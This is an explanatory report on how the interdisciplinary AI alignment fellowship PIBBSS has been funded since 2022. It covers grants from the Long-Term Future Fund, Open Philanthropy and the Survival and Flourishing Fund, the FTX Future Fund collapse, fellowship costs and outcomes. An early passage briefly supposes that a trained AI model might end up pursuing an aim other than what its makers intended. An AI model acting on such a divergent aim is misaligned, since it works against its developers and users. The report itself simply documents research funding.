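# How PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary AI alignment fellowship, has been funded since 2022

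## What PIBBSS does, and the Long-Term Future Fund grant that started it

PIBBSS is a research programme that brings scientists and philosophers from outside computer science into work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the organisation later changed its name to Principles of Intelligence. Nora Ammann and a colleague who signs as TJ developed the idea and ran the first summer fellowship in 2022. The programme runs on philanthropic grants, and it started with $305,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2021.

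PIBBSS focuses on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. This is difficult because engineers train modern AI models instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts a model until it scores well, but the model may have acquired an aim that only resembles the one its makers intended. Many alignment researchers worry most about systems far more capable than any they can test, so they have to reason about systems that do not exist yet.

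Other disciplines have long studied brains, evolving populations, markets and legal systems. PIBBSS bets that intelligent behaviour follows some of the same principles in natural and artificial systems, so that knowledge of the first can help with the second. In the usual example, natural selection favoured reproduction for billions of years and produced humans, who want many other things and use contraception. Alignment researchers ask whether an AI model could similarly end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

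Such analogies can mislead as easily as they can help. In its account of the first summer, PIBBSS wrote that researchers must watch for where natural systems and AI designs differ, and said it was sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it". A project needed a specific reason to expect that one field would be useful to the other.

The PIBBSS fellowship pays researchers, usually at PhD level or above, to spend about three months on one alignment project, usually with an experienced alignment researcher as mentor. The mentor supplements the fellow's knowledge of their own discipline with knowledge of which alignment questions are open and worth working on. For the first summer, with a January 2022 application deadline, PIBBSS invited applicants from fields including evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics, political economy, legal theory and statistical mechanics. Its partners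 were the Swiss and Stanford existential risk initiatives and a research centre at Charles University in Prague. In the announcement, PIBBSS thanked one funder, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

### The decision to fund it

The LTFF was part of EA Funds, which distributes donations from people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how money and careers can do the most good. Its managers, mostly part-time, used donations to fund work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The fund's report on its grants from the second half of 2021, *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), lists 34 grantees and about $2.08 million in grants. The managers accepted 54% of the applications that passed a first screening. PIBBSS received the largest listed grant, close to 15% of the total.

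The entry lists the recipient as "EA Switzerland/PIBBSS Fellowship". EA Switzerland is a national effective altruism group. It presumably received the money because PIBBSS had no legal entity of its own, though the entry includes no explanation.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and one of the report's four authors, evaluated the application. In a one-paragraph explanation, he wrote that the fund decided to pay mainly because of the "strong selection of mentors" who wanted to take part. The programme had not yet chosen any fellows, so the alignment researchers who had agreed to give up part of their summer were about the best evidence it could offer. Mentors are scarce in the field, and their willingness suggested that people who knew the open problems thought outsiders might help with them, though it was much weaker evidence about who would apply.

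PIBBSS was looking for people with strong backgrounds in other disciplines and perhaps little knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism. Hubinger's main reservation was that they might not stay and keep doing good safety work after the summer, which left him "somewhat concerned." A neuroscientist with good academic prospects, for example, could return to neuroscience. If most fellows returned to their own fields, the grant would have funded only a summer of research by people new to AI safety.

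Hubinger recommended the grant anyway. He thought the field badly needed such people and that the grant would at least provide information about how well the field could retain them. The second reason makes the grant partly an experiment, and a cheap one if the result could guide later, larger grants. But in his note, Hubinger did not specify how many fellows would have to stay, for how long, or who would check. The LTFF could also have compared PIBBSS with SERI MATS, an eight-week programme to which it gave $316,000 in June 2022. SERI MATS also paired newcomers with alignment mentors but did not set out to recruit from distant disciplines. Counting how many people from each programme were still in the field two years later would have helped answer his question.

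The fund published none of this reasoning until August 2022, when the fellowship was well under way. In the comments on the forum version of the report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *Long-Term Future Fund*), one reader asked why it had taken more than eight months. The head of EA Funds replied that the managers had limited time to divide between write-ups and grantmaking. The fund also showed its reports to grantees before publication, so the organisers had the chance to read this short account first. It is to the credit of both sides that the doubt about retention stayed in.

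### Where the fund's own money came from

The LTFF was also raising money from larger institutions at the time. Bergal and colleagues list two large grants that it received at the end of 2021: $1,417,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy. SFF recommends grants, which a few wealthy donors then pay, and its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source of the first grant. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The two grants total exactly $4 million, perhaps because Open Philanthropy set its share to reach a round figure, but neither page confirms this.

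These grants to the LTFF matter for how independent PIBBSS's early support was, although money in a pooled fund can't be traced and the LTFF may well have paid PIBBSS before they arrived. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, worked at Open Philanthropy and expected the fund to rely mainly on larger funders from then on. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, the year of the next PIBBSS grant. The LTFF's managers made their own decisions, but much of the money they gave away came from donors PIBBSS could also approach directly.

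### What the first summer cost

The fellowship ran for twelve weeks, from mid-June to early September 2022, and PIBBSS paid each of its 20 fellows $3,000 a month. Twelve weeks is slightly less than three months, so these payments totaled at most $180,000. That is 59% of the $305,000 grant and would have left at least $125,000 for everything else.

The LTFF paid more than that for the same summer. *April 2023*, the fund's next report, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, lists a grant of $180,200 to Nora Ammann, approved in June 2022, the month the fellowship began. Its stated purpose was to take more fellows than originally planned and to set up a local residency. The sum nearly matches the whole stipend bill, but this looks like chance. The second grant brought the LTFF's contribution to $485,200, or about $24,000 per fellow. Stipends account for no more than 37% of that total. The fund also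 gave one fellow, Josiah Lopez-Wild, $2,500 towards a computer.

The remaining $305,000 or so had to cover organisers' pay, two research retreats (one outside Oxford and one near Prague), help with travel and accommodation, and a shared office in Prague for fellows who wanted to work there. It also had to cover a six-week reading group on AI risk before the summer and a talk roughly every two weeks during it. That share of the total is plausible for a programme in which newcomers need a lot of teaching and the fellows and mentors live in different places. PIBBSS published no breakdown, so the split between staff, travel and events is unknown.

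### What came of it

PIBBSS attracted applicants easily. Of the 121 people who applied, about 60 received a work task, about 40 had an interview, and 20 accepted places. Around five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, and the rest from economics, chemistry and computational social science. Few applicants came from law or political theory, which PIBBSS considered a missed opportunity. Fourteen mentors took part.

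The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Their examples include work on how brains shape their own reward signals and on how well humans could resist manipulation by future AI systems. The LTFF's funding alone comes to roughly $49,000 to $81,000 for each of these fellows, assuming the other fellows' summers produced nothing of value.

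Judging by one summer, PIBBSS's approach worked best on the topics furthest from practical use. About half the projects on the theory of agency, complex systems and digital minds gained momentum. These topics already share a vocabulary with philosophy, physics or cognitive science, so fellows could start contributing quickly. Results were less even in prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built with current machine-learning methods. Fellows there had to invent much of the vocabulary before they could apply ideas from their own fields, and those who succeeded tended to know some machine learning already. Mentors were also less enthusiastic about these projects afterwards. PIBBSS acknowledged that the first set of topics helps safety mostly indirectly and that prosaic work is closest to practical methods.

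Hubinger's reason for funding the programme held up reasonably well. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Six rated the fellowship a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two rated it equally good.

The organisers said the main failure was that too little of the research was written up in a form others could read. They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to hold work back for papers when a forum post would have been quicker.

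In a comment under the report on the EA Forum, a reader asked why PIBBSS had praised several projects without linking to any of them. Another comment suggested that there might be nothing to link to yet. PIBBSS replied that it had written the post for people running similar programmes and had left out individual projects on purpose. It said that one team had already posted two updates and some fellows had submitted papers. Others were continuing their projects or checking whether publication could do harm, and some had worked mainly to inform a mentor's research. The organisers had left such choices to fellows and mentors, and they offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation with anyone assessing the projects.

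These are decent reasons for a delay, but they left outside readers with almost no way to check the figure of six to ten. A grantmaker who took up the offer could have learned more.

### Whether the fellows stayed

The organisers wrote that they had not seen the worry about retention confirmed, but that it was "largely too early to tell". The cohort was the kind Hubinger had in mind. Six fellows had almost no earlier contact with AI risk, ten knew of the subject but not its technical side, and only four had technical exposure. PIBBSS believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to twelve of the 20. It said that some had changed their research direction or taken jobs, but not how many.

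LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page, an index on the online forum where much alignment research appears, dates this account to 11 December 2022, three months after the fellowship ended. By then the organisers could report what fellows had started, including between three and five lasting collaborations and a workshop on AI risk that one fellow was organising at a 2023 conference on artificial life. They could not know who would still be working on alignment in 2025, which was what Hubinger had doubts about. The figure of twelve is weaker still, because it rests on a guess about what people would have done without the programme. The organisers' frankness about the missing publications makes the rest of the account easier to believe, but they also had an interest in the answer, because they had already applied for money to run the fellowship again.

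Later evidence is limited but leans in their favour. In its call for 2024 applicants, PIBBSS wrote that past fellows had gone on to work at the AI company Anthropic, at the safety group Apart Research, or as its own research affiliates, but this was recruitment material and gave no numbers. The LTFF's grant lists provide one independent example. In January 2023 Lopez-Wild, the fellow with the computer, received $8,000 as a PhD student doing research related to AI safety. One case is weak evidence about 20 people, and a list of where the 2022 fellows worked two or three years later would settle most of the question.

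### The later LTFF grants

The fund made two more grants. In March 2023 it awarded $100,000 so that the second fellowship could take six more fellows, or about $16,700 each. That is well below the 2022 average, as one would expect, since adding fellows doesn't raise a programme's fixed costs. Linchuan Zhang of the LTFF recorded that a year later $103,822 went to Epistea, a Prague charity that received grants on PIBBSS's behalf, for the 2024 fellowship, a reading group and support for more established researchers.

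| Decision | Amount | Stated purpose | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | $305,000 | A summer fellowship of 10–12 weeks | One paragraph |
| June 2022 | $180,200 | More fellows than planned; a local residency | None |
| March 2023 | $100,000 | Six additional fellows | None |
| March 2024 | $103,822 | One year of several programmes | None |

The four grants total $689,022. Most of these figures are awards, and the LTFF did not always pay what it awarded. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million. The lists do not mark any PIBBSS grant as unpaid.

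The public record of each of the last three grants is only a line or two long, and Zhang notes that such descriptions usually come from the applicants. Bergal and colleagues explain that the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, when money for long-term causes shrank after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants from that year. PIBBSS met the higher standard in March 2023, three months after publishing its mixed report on the first summer, so the managers evidently still thought the programme worth funding. They did not write down whether they had learned anything about retention by then. The LTFF no longer takes applications. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.

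## What the collapse of the FTX Future Fund meant for PIBBSS

The FTX Future Fund, one of the largest funders of AI alignment, collapsed in November 2022 while PIBBSS was raising money for its second fellowship. The fund had launched in late February that year, financed mainly by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The public record does not show a grant from it to PIBBSS, but the collapse made money scarcer across the field, and PIBBSS had to raise its 2023 budget in those conditions.

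### How the Future Fund gave money away

The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's exchange, and supported work on humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff wanted to spend a lot quickly and to test several ways of finding projects. In its first public update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June. By September 2022 it had committed more than $160 million.

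The fund held a three-week open call from 28 February and accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications, or 4%. It also gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and let them choose whom to support. Staff checked each choice mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants totalling about $31 million. Staff found another 25 recipients themselves, and the grants to them made up more than half of all the money granted.

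Regranting would have suited a programme like PIBBSS, because one sympathetic regrantor could have funded it within days, whereas applicants to the open call competed with 1,700 others. The fund had also made 76 grants for AI work by mid-June, worth about $20 million, which was more money than the LTFF recommended for all subjects from January 2022 to April 2023.

### Whether PIBBSS had a grant

A copy of the fund's public database dated 27 July 2022 lists 112 grants and regrants, none of them to PIBBSS. It also lists none to EA Switzerland, Nora Ammann or Epistea, the recipients of the LTFF's grants for the programme. The two closest entries are $52,000 for a year's rent and furniture at an effective altruism office in Zurich, and $60,000 for a six-week summer residency on AI safety in Berkeley. PIBBSS held its residency in Prague.

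The fund supported programmes with aims similar to those of PIBBSS. It recommended $290,000 for AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together on research projects, and up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine-learning safety for up to 100 students. A grant to PIBBSS is therefore plausible enough to need ruling out.

The list can't quite do that, because it is far from complete. The fund's own count from mid-June, six weeks earlier, is much longer:

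| Size of grant | Fund's count, mid-June 2022 | Entries in the copy, 27 July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 | 14 |
| $50,000 to under $500,000 | 102 | 69 |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | 29 |
| Total | 262 | 112 |

The four LTFF grants for PIBBSS's programmes were all between $100,000 and $305,000. The copy lists about two thirds of the mid-sized grants the fund had made, so it would more likely than not include a grant of PIBBSS's usual size. A small grant to a single fellow would probably be missing. Coverage of regrants is especially thin, with only 46 of at least 168 listed. The copy even omits a regrant that the FTX Future Fund had publicised in its update, $200,000 to the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute for a programming language.

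The copy also doesn't cover the fund's last three and a half months. Grants were added to the online list during that time, and at least one was removed, a $470,000 grant to the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship that was listed on 31 August 2022.

PIBBSS's own write-ups of its first two summers and its announcement of the second fellowship do not mention FTX. Neither does Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, which names PIBBSS among the projects the charity supported. Epistea wrote that it had no institutional funding and depended on project money and overhead fees from other projects. None of these pages is a financial statement, though, and after November 2022 a grantee had little reason to advertise a connection with FTX, so the omissions are some evidence, but weaker evidence than the list.

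The LTFF had approved its first grant to PIBBSS before the Future Fund opened, so the 2022 fellowship could start without Bankman-Fried's money. When the organisers wanted to take more fellows that June, they got the extra money from the LTFF too. The Future Fund was then making grants faster than anyone else in the field, and PIBBSS may have asked it for money as well, but the fellowship did not need both funders.

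By the autumn PIBBSS was preparing a second summer fellowship and had advertised for a full-time project manager to run it, who would start by early October and manage one to three people. PIBBSS therefore had, or expected to have, money for at least one salary before FTX failed, but the source is not clear from the advertisement. There is some reason to doubt that it was the Future Fund, because the fund's open call had closed in March, it had no plans to repeat the call soon, and its trial of regranting was due to end around October. PIBBSS could still have approached the fund's staff directly, and an application under discussion in November would not appear in any list of grants.

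PIBBSS probably had no sizeable grant from the Future Fund, though a small or late one is possible. A full list of the foundation's payments, if the bankruptcy produced one, would settle the question.

### The collapse and the fear of repayment

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team announced its resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund. He denied this, but a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

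The fund had promised money that it had not yet paid, and some grantees had already made plans that depended on it. Reuters (2023) spoke to Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge in the philosophy of computer science, who had to leave his studies when his FTX funding fell through. The fund's five team members wrote in their farewell post that they regretted the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" of their grantees. Fortune (2022) reported within days of the bankruptcy that recipients outside AI research, including in biotechnology and journalism, were also trying to fill gaps in their budgets.

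Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it. US law allows the managers of a bankrupt company to recover some of the payments it made before it failed and share them among its creditors, who in this case included FTX customers owed enormous sums. A researcher who had spent a grant on rent might have to repay it from other money. ABI noted that some grantees tried to return their grants before a court could order them to. Even this was hard to do with confidence, because FTX's representatives would not tell Reuters whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy.

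If PIBBSS had no FTX grant, it avoided the first two problems but still faced the third, competition for the remaining money. Grantees who had lost their funding now applied to the same few institutions as everyone else. Monthly applications to the LTFF rose from an average of 69 in 2022 to 90 in early 2023, although growing public interest in AI probably also contributed. By 3 July 2023, the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending. Bergal and colleagues reported that they had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met their raised standard.

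The collapse also made grantmakers reconsider sums they had approved easily a year earlier. Linchuan Zhang of the LTFF wrote that a $200,000 grant from early 2022 was "arguably much more costly now than a year ago", since so much else had lost its funding. Oliver Habryka, another manager, was undecided about whether the field should accept lower stipends, and lose some talented people, to survive the next such shock. PIBBSS's stipends were already modest by the fund's standards, since Habryka's starting point was 30% below industry pay. PIBBSS was therefore less exposed to this rethink than researchers on full-year salaries.

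### Open Philanthropy's grant

Open Philanthropy was the obvious place to turn. Soon after the collapse, it invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on biosecurity, AI risk or the growth of the effective altruism community. It said that it guaranteed no funding and would judge these applications by the same standard as any other in its long-term programmes. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 through this process to help individual grantees change careers, and recorded each grant to an affected organisation separately.

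PIBBSS received $239,000 from Open Philanthropy in March 2023. The timing fits the call for people who had lost Future Fund money, but nothing shows that PIBBSS had lost any. In its short notice of the grant, Open Philanthropy gave the purpose as a summer research fellowship for academics and did not mention FTX. That doesn't rule out a connection, because support for affected organisations was spread over ordinary grant pages. The simpler explanation is that PIBBSS applied in the normal way. It had written in December that it was seeking money for a second summer, which it would have needed whether or not FTX had survived.

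Open Philanthropy published no reasons for the decision and no doubts about it, so it is unclear whether it had examined the first summer's results. It filed the grant under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, although PIBBSS's work could also have been filed as research. This suggests that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to bring in new people. If so, Evan Hubinger's earlier question of whether fellows would stay mattered as much to Open Philanthropy as to the LTFF.

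The LTFF added $100,000 for six more fellows in the same month. PIBBSS accepted 18 fellows, which would fit a plan for 12 on Open Philanthropy's money and six on the LTFF's, though neither funder described it that way. The two grants come to $339,000, or about $18,800 per fellow, compared with about $24,000 per fellow from the LTFF in 2022. The 2023 programme does not look cheaper, since it housed the whole cohort for six weeks. Either the organisers had learned to spend less or they covered part of it with other money. Jaan Tallinn gave PIBBSS $186,000 for the organisation as a whole, which Longterm Wiki's *General Support of PIBBSS* assigns to SFF's second round of 2023.

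Applicants for the second summer had little sign of these funding problems. PIBBSS set their deadline for 5 February 2023, a month before the date of either grant. The organisers may have had informal assurances by then. If not, they were recruiting for a programme whose main funding was undecided, when such grants were harder to get than they had been in years.

### The 2023 fellowship

The second fellowship ran from mid-June to mid-September 2023. *Open Thread 259*, on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, had advertised it with the same stipend as before, $3,000 a month. At that rate, stipends for 18 fellows over three months come to $162,000, a little under half the two grants' total. The rest had to help cover two research retreats of four to five days, the accommodation and office in Prague, and the organisers' time, about one and a half full-time jobs.

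The most visible change between the 2022 and 2023 summers was that fellows spent more time together. In 2022 they could choose to work from Prague, but in 2023 all of them spent the second six weeks there, in a shared space that Epistea ran. The two organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), thought this contributed a good deal to the research and to fellows' motivation. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during those weeks.

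Eleven mentors took part, down from 14, and a few fellows worked without one. PIBBSS allowed this only where it liked the proposed research and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone. It later judged that the arrangement had gone well. This result is useful to funders because finding more experienced alignment researchers is harder than funding more stipends. The result also weakens the LTFF's original case for the programme, which rested on the mentors.

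The organisers' biggest complaint about 2022 had been that too little of the work reached readers. This time each fellow had to submit a report at the start, middle and end of the summer, setting out the goal, the plan and how the project might fail. The fellowship closed with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The account also has an appendix describing each fellow's project, even where the fellow had submitted nothing in writing, so outsiders could now check the quality of the research directly.

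The projects were varied. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, published a paper proposing that AI developers be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause, with punitive damages to account for disasters too large to insure. Matthew Lutz used his background in the collective behaviour of army ants to ask what groups of language models might do that a single model would not. Nischal Mainali applied geometric methods from neuroscience to the internals of language models. Most of the cohort drew on natural rather than social systems, so PIBBSS still had the shortage of social scientists it had regretted in 2022.

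Fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average than the first cohort, and most had or were finishing a doctorate. Their experience probably helps explain the better output, and makes it hard to say how much the new reports and the residency achieved by themselves. The organisers were "positively surprised" by how many fellows remained committed to work on AI risk, and believed that the programme had caused more moves into the field than in 2022, although experienced researchers might have been harder to retain because they have more to give up by leaving their discipline. Some fellows had joined safety organisations such as Apart Research, others taught university courses on AI safety, and some became PIBBSS affiliates, the more established researchers whom it began to support full-time in January 2024. Nora and Dusan did not give the number of fellows in any of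 these groups.

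## Three rounds of support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn committed $1.44 million to PIBBSS through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Of this, $994,000 was a pledge that depended on other donors, and the remaining $446,000 had no such condition.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it helps donors decide where to give. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created it largely so that he would not have to make these decisions himself. Tallinn could then honestly tell people that there was no point in asking him for money.

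### How an application becomes a grant

An organisation uses one form to apply for the next round and can also use it to request a speculation grant, an early payment for applicants who can't wait for the round to finish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund first made this request compulsory in 2024, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. An applicant now needs to receive a speculation grant to be sure the round's evaluators will consider it.

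About 40 people, called speculators, decide on these early grants. Tallinn supplies their budgets, which average around $500,000, and each speculator can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. After the round, SFF adjusts the speculator's budget according to how highly the evaluators rated the grant. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of a speculator with $200,000 who grants $50,000. The evaluators consider this grant as useful as $33,000 spent on the best thing in the round. If Tallinn has chosen to triple such values that year, the speculator gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to give. Speculators therefore have a reason to predict what the evaluators will favor, but they don't have to follow it.

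SFF calls its evaluators recommenders. There were six in the second half of 2023 and twelve in each of the next two rounds. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. A recommender might think, for example, that the first $50,000 for a fellowship is as valuable as anything in the round, and that later dollars are worth less and less until, at $300,000, more money would achieve nothing.

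The S-Process, short for Simulation Process, turns these curves into funding amounts. A program takes the recommenders in turn and allocates money to the applicants for which each recommender places the highest value on the next dollar (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders look at the result, vote on which cases to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting. One enthusiastic recommender can get an organisation funded even if all the others are indifferent. SFF intends this, and warns that the amounts do not represent the group's average opinion.

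Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. He can also give on his own judgment, as in 2023, when he gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for which the recommenders had chosen $223,000.

The money then goes to a registered charity, which for PIBBSS was at first Epistea, its fiscal sponsor. Epistea did the same for at least four other projects in SFF's 2024 round, including the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Epistea's overhead fees may have left PIBBSS with slightly less to spend than these amounts.

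| Round | Recommended | Speculation grant | Matching pledge | Free of conditions on other donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second half | $186,000 | None listed | None | $186,000 |
| 2024 | $49,000 | $240,000 | None | $240,000 |
| 2025 | $1,014,000 | $20,000 | Up to $994,000 | $20,000 |

### 2023: general support through Epistea

SFF recommended the $186,000 for general support, so PIBBSS could spend it as it saw fit. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy had until then restricted their grants to the summer fellowship. The sum would have paid the summer stipends of about 20 fellows. It may have helped PIBBSS begin supporting affiliates full-time in January 2024, but there is no public account of how PIBBSS spent it. SFF's list also records recommendations rather than completed payments.

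The grant was about 2% of the $9.16 million that the S-Process allocated in that round. Tallinn was also the largest donor to Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time. Lightspeed set its grant amounts first so that SFF could avoid overfunding applicants to both. SFF's combined table lists no grants to PIBBSS from Lightspeed or from the round's other donor, the Future of Life Institute.

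### 2024: an advance larger than the recommendation

In 2024 one or more speculators gave PIBBSS $240,000 before the round closed. The recommenders then arrived at $49,000.

SFF deducts any speculation grant from the final recommended amount and pays the remainder. If the speculation grant is larger, the applicant keeps the excess but receives nothing further. PIBBSS had a speculation grant of $240,000 and a final recommendation of $49,000, so it kept the $240,000, which was $191,000 more than the recommended amount.

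These two figures come from an unofficial table of the round's results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) did not list PIBBSS as of May 2025, and Longterm Wiki lists SFF grants to it for 2023 and 2025 only. SFF put the total paid in excess of its recommendations at $0.85 million, and seven other organisations on its list account for all of that. Including PIBBSS would bring the total to more than $1 million, so a single forgotten row would not explain its absence from the list.

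SFF says its list covers "most" recommendations. Nine other organisations in the unofficial table are also missing from the list, and seven of them, like PIBBSS, had received more in advance than the recommenders chose to give. SFF may have left out some organisations because it owed them nothing more, though it listed others in the same position. The $240,000 is probably right, but it is the least certain of the three rounds' figures.

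The $49,000 is the point after which, according to the calculation, there were better uses for the next dollar. The recommenders may well have thought that another $100,000 for PIBBSS would do good, so the figure doesn't show that they thought it deserved only a fifth of what it had received. They also had little reason to refine their curves, because a recommendation below $240,000 could change only the speculators' future budgets, not what PIBBSS received.

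SERI MATS, the mentoring programme that the LTFF also funded, had an even wider gap in 2023 between the $885,000 that speculators had granted and the $48,000 that the recommenders then chose. The recommenders' figure was low partly because Lightspeed had already recommended nearly $300,000. A year later SFF's recommenders chose $639,000 for it, so a small recommendation in one round does not mean the next will be small.

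Still, the 2024 result was a weak endorsement. All $49,000 came from the Main Track, which had six recommenders. The three on the Freedom Track, one of two specialised panels that SFF introduced that year, recommended nothing for PIBBSS, as did a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. SFF also calculated how the recommenders would have distributed another $10 million, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) does not appear to list PIBBSS among the beneficiaries.

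The speculation grant is better evidence of enthusiasm, since only four organisations on SFF's 2024 list received more in advance. But that enthusiasm may have been one person's. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* cautions that speculators choose as individuals and that their grants may not fit SFF's long-term vision.

### 2025: a pledge of up to $994,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a total of $1,014,000 for PIBBSS. PIBBSS had already received $20,000 of this as a speculation grant. The other $994,000 was a matching pledge, a promise to add money in proportion to what other donors gave, so PIBBSS would have received none of it if no one else had donated. The money was payable to Principles of Intelligence, the organisation's own legal entity under its new name, and no longer went through Epistea.

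PIBBSS requested most of these terms itself. Applicants choose how much they would like as an ordinary grant before matching begins, and the figures suggest that PIBBSS asked for no more than $20,000. It also chose the matching rate, one dollar for each dollar raised, and the deadline of 30 June 2026. The pledge to PIBBSS was the second largest of 29, after one to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation.

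Asking for a match made a larger recommendation more likely. SFF multiplies each recommender's curve by the expected value of a grant with the outside donations it attracts, divided by its expected value without them. At PIBBSS's rate, this multiplier can approach two but can't exceed it if later dollars are worth less than earlier ones. If a recommender rated PIBBSS's next dollar at 0.5, where 1 is the best use of money in the round, a multiplier of 1.6 would raise it to 0.8, ahead of a rival at 0.7 that wanted an ordinary grant. SFF has not published the multiplier it used for PIBBSS.

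The recommenders also had more to give in 2025, when SFF recommended $34.33 million, up from $19.01 million the year before. The Freedom Track's share rose from $3.29 million to $13.99 million, and that track accounted for $1,002,000 of PIBBSS's total. The six Main Track recommenders together accounted for the other $12,000, and the simulated average recommender again chose nothing. At least one person on a panel of three was willing to back PIBBSS heavily, on terms that made backing it more attractive, so the rise from $49,000 to $1,014,000 doesn't mean that SFF's evaluators as a group thought 20 times better of it.

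### Which donations count

To be matched, outside money had to reach PIBBSS after SFF announced the pledge, which it expected to do by the end of September 2025, and by the June deadline. Donors could have promised the money earlier and did not need to know about the match. They could be individuals, foundations or companies. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* allowed PIBBSS to claim matching money after each quarter for which at least $10,000 was due, by submitting its acknowledgements to donors.

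At a rate of one to one, and assuming that each quarter passed this minimum, the pledge would have worked like this:

| Eligible donations | Tallinn adds | Total with the $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $620,000 |
| $994,000 | $994,000 | $2,008,000 |
| $1,500,000 | $994,000 | $2,514,000 |

Donations from Tallinn or from organisations he funds did not count. This would probably have ruled out a grant from the LTFF, which had received large sums from him through SFF.

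Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records that Open Philanthropy, which does not count Tallinn among its main funders, recommended $1,686,290 to PIBBSS in 2025. If enough of that money arrived after SFF's announcement, PIBBSS could have claimed the entire pledge without finding a new donor, which would have defeated much of the pledge's purpose. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) describes an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were becoming "ridiculously contested". SFF lets applicants exclude a regular large donor from the match, but whether PIBBSS excluded Open Philanthropy is not public.

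The deadline has passed, and there is no public figure for how much PIBBSS raised or how much Tallinn added. Raising the full amount would not have guaranteed payment, since SFF describes these pledges as non-binding and subject to checks and the donor's final approval. Some other recipients advertised their pledges. For example, Modeling Cooperation, a small group that builds tools for research on AI competition, told donors that it had a match of up to $26,000 and needed to raise $10,000 to receive any of it. No similar appeal from PIBBSS has come to light, perhaps because it expected the money to come from institutions.

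### The 2026 round

SFF ran another round in 2026, with applications due by 22 April and an estimated $20–40 million to distribute. Dustin Moskovitz of Open Philanthropy joined Tallinn as a donor. SFF lists Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) as the receiving charity for research by the Agent Foundations Field Network, with amounts of $37,000 and $166,000. This money is for the network, whose 2025 recommendation went through a different charity. Epistea had once played the same role for PIBBSS. It is unclear whether Principles of Intelligence also received a 2026 recommendation for its own work.

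### Amounts without reasons

SFF published no reasons for its decisions on PIBBSS. Its grant lists give only the amounts, the receiving charity and the words "general support". They do mark grants that a recommender wanted to publicly disown, but PIBBSS's entries for 2023 and 2025 are not marked.

Recommenders may publish their views, and Mowshowitz, who sat on the Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025, has explained his general approach. In 2025 he gave low priority to programmes that develop talent because he expected others to fund them. He valued unconventional technical research, including agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems work. PIBBSS does some of both, so the first preference counts against it and the second counts in its favour. He also included PIBBSS in his guide for donors, which is a favourable judgement because he left out organisations that he considered a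 poor use of extra money. But he warned that he had no time to investigate every promising applicant seriously, and the guide does not show how much of the $1,002,000 came from him.

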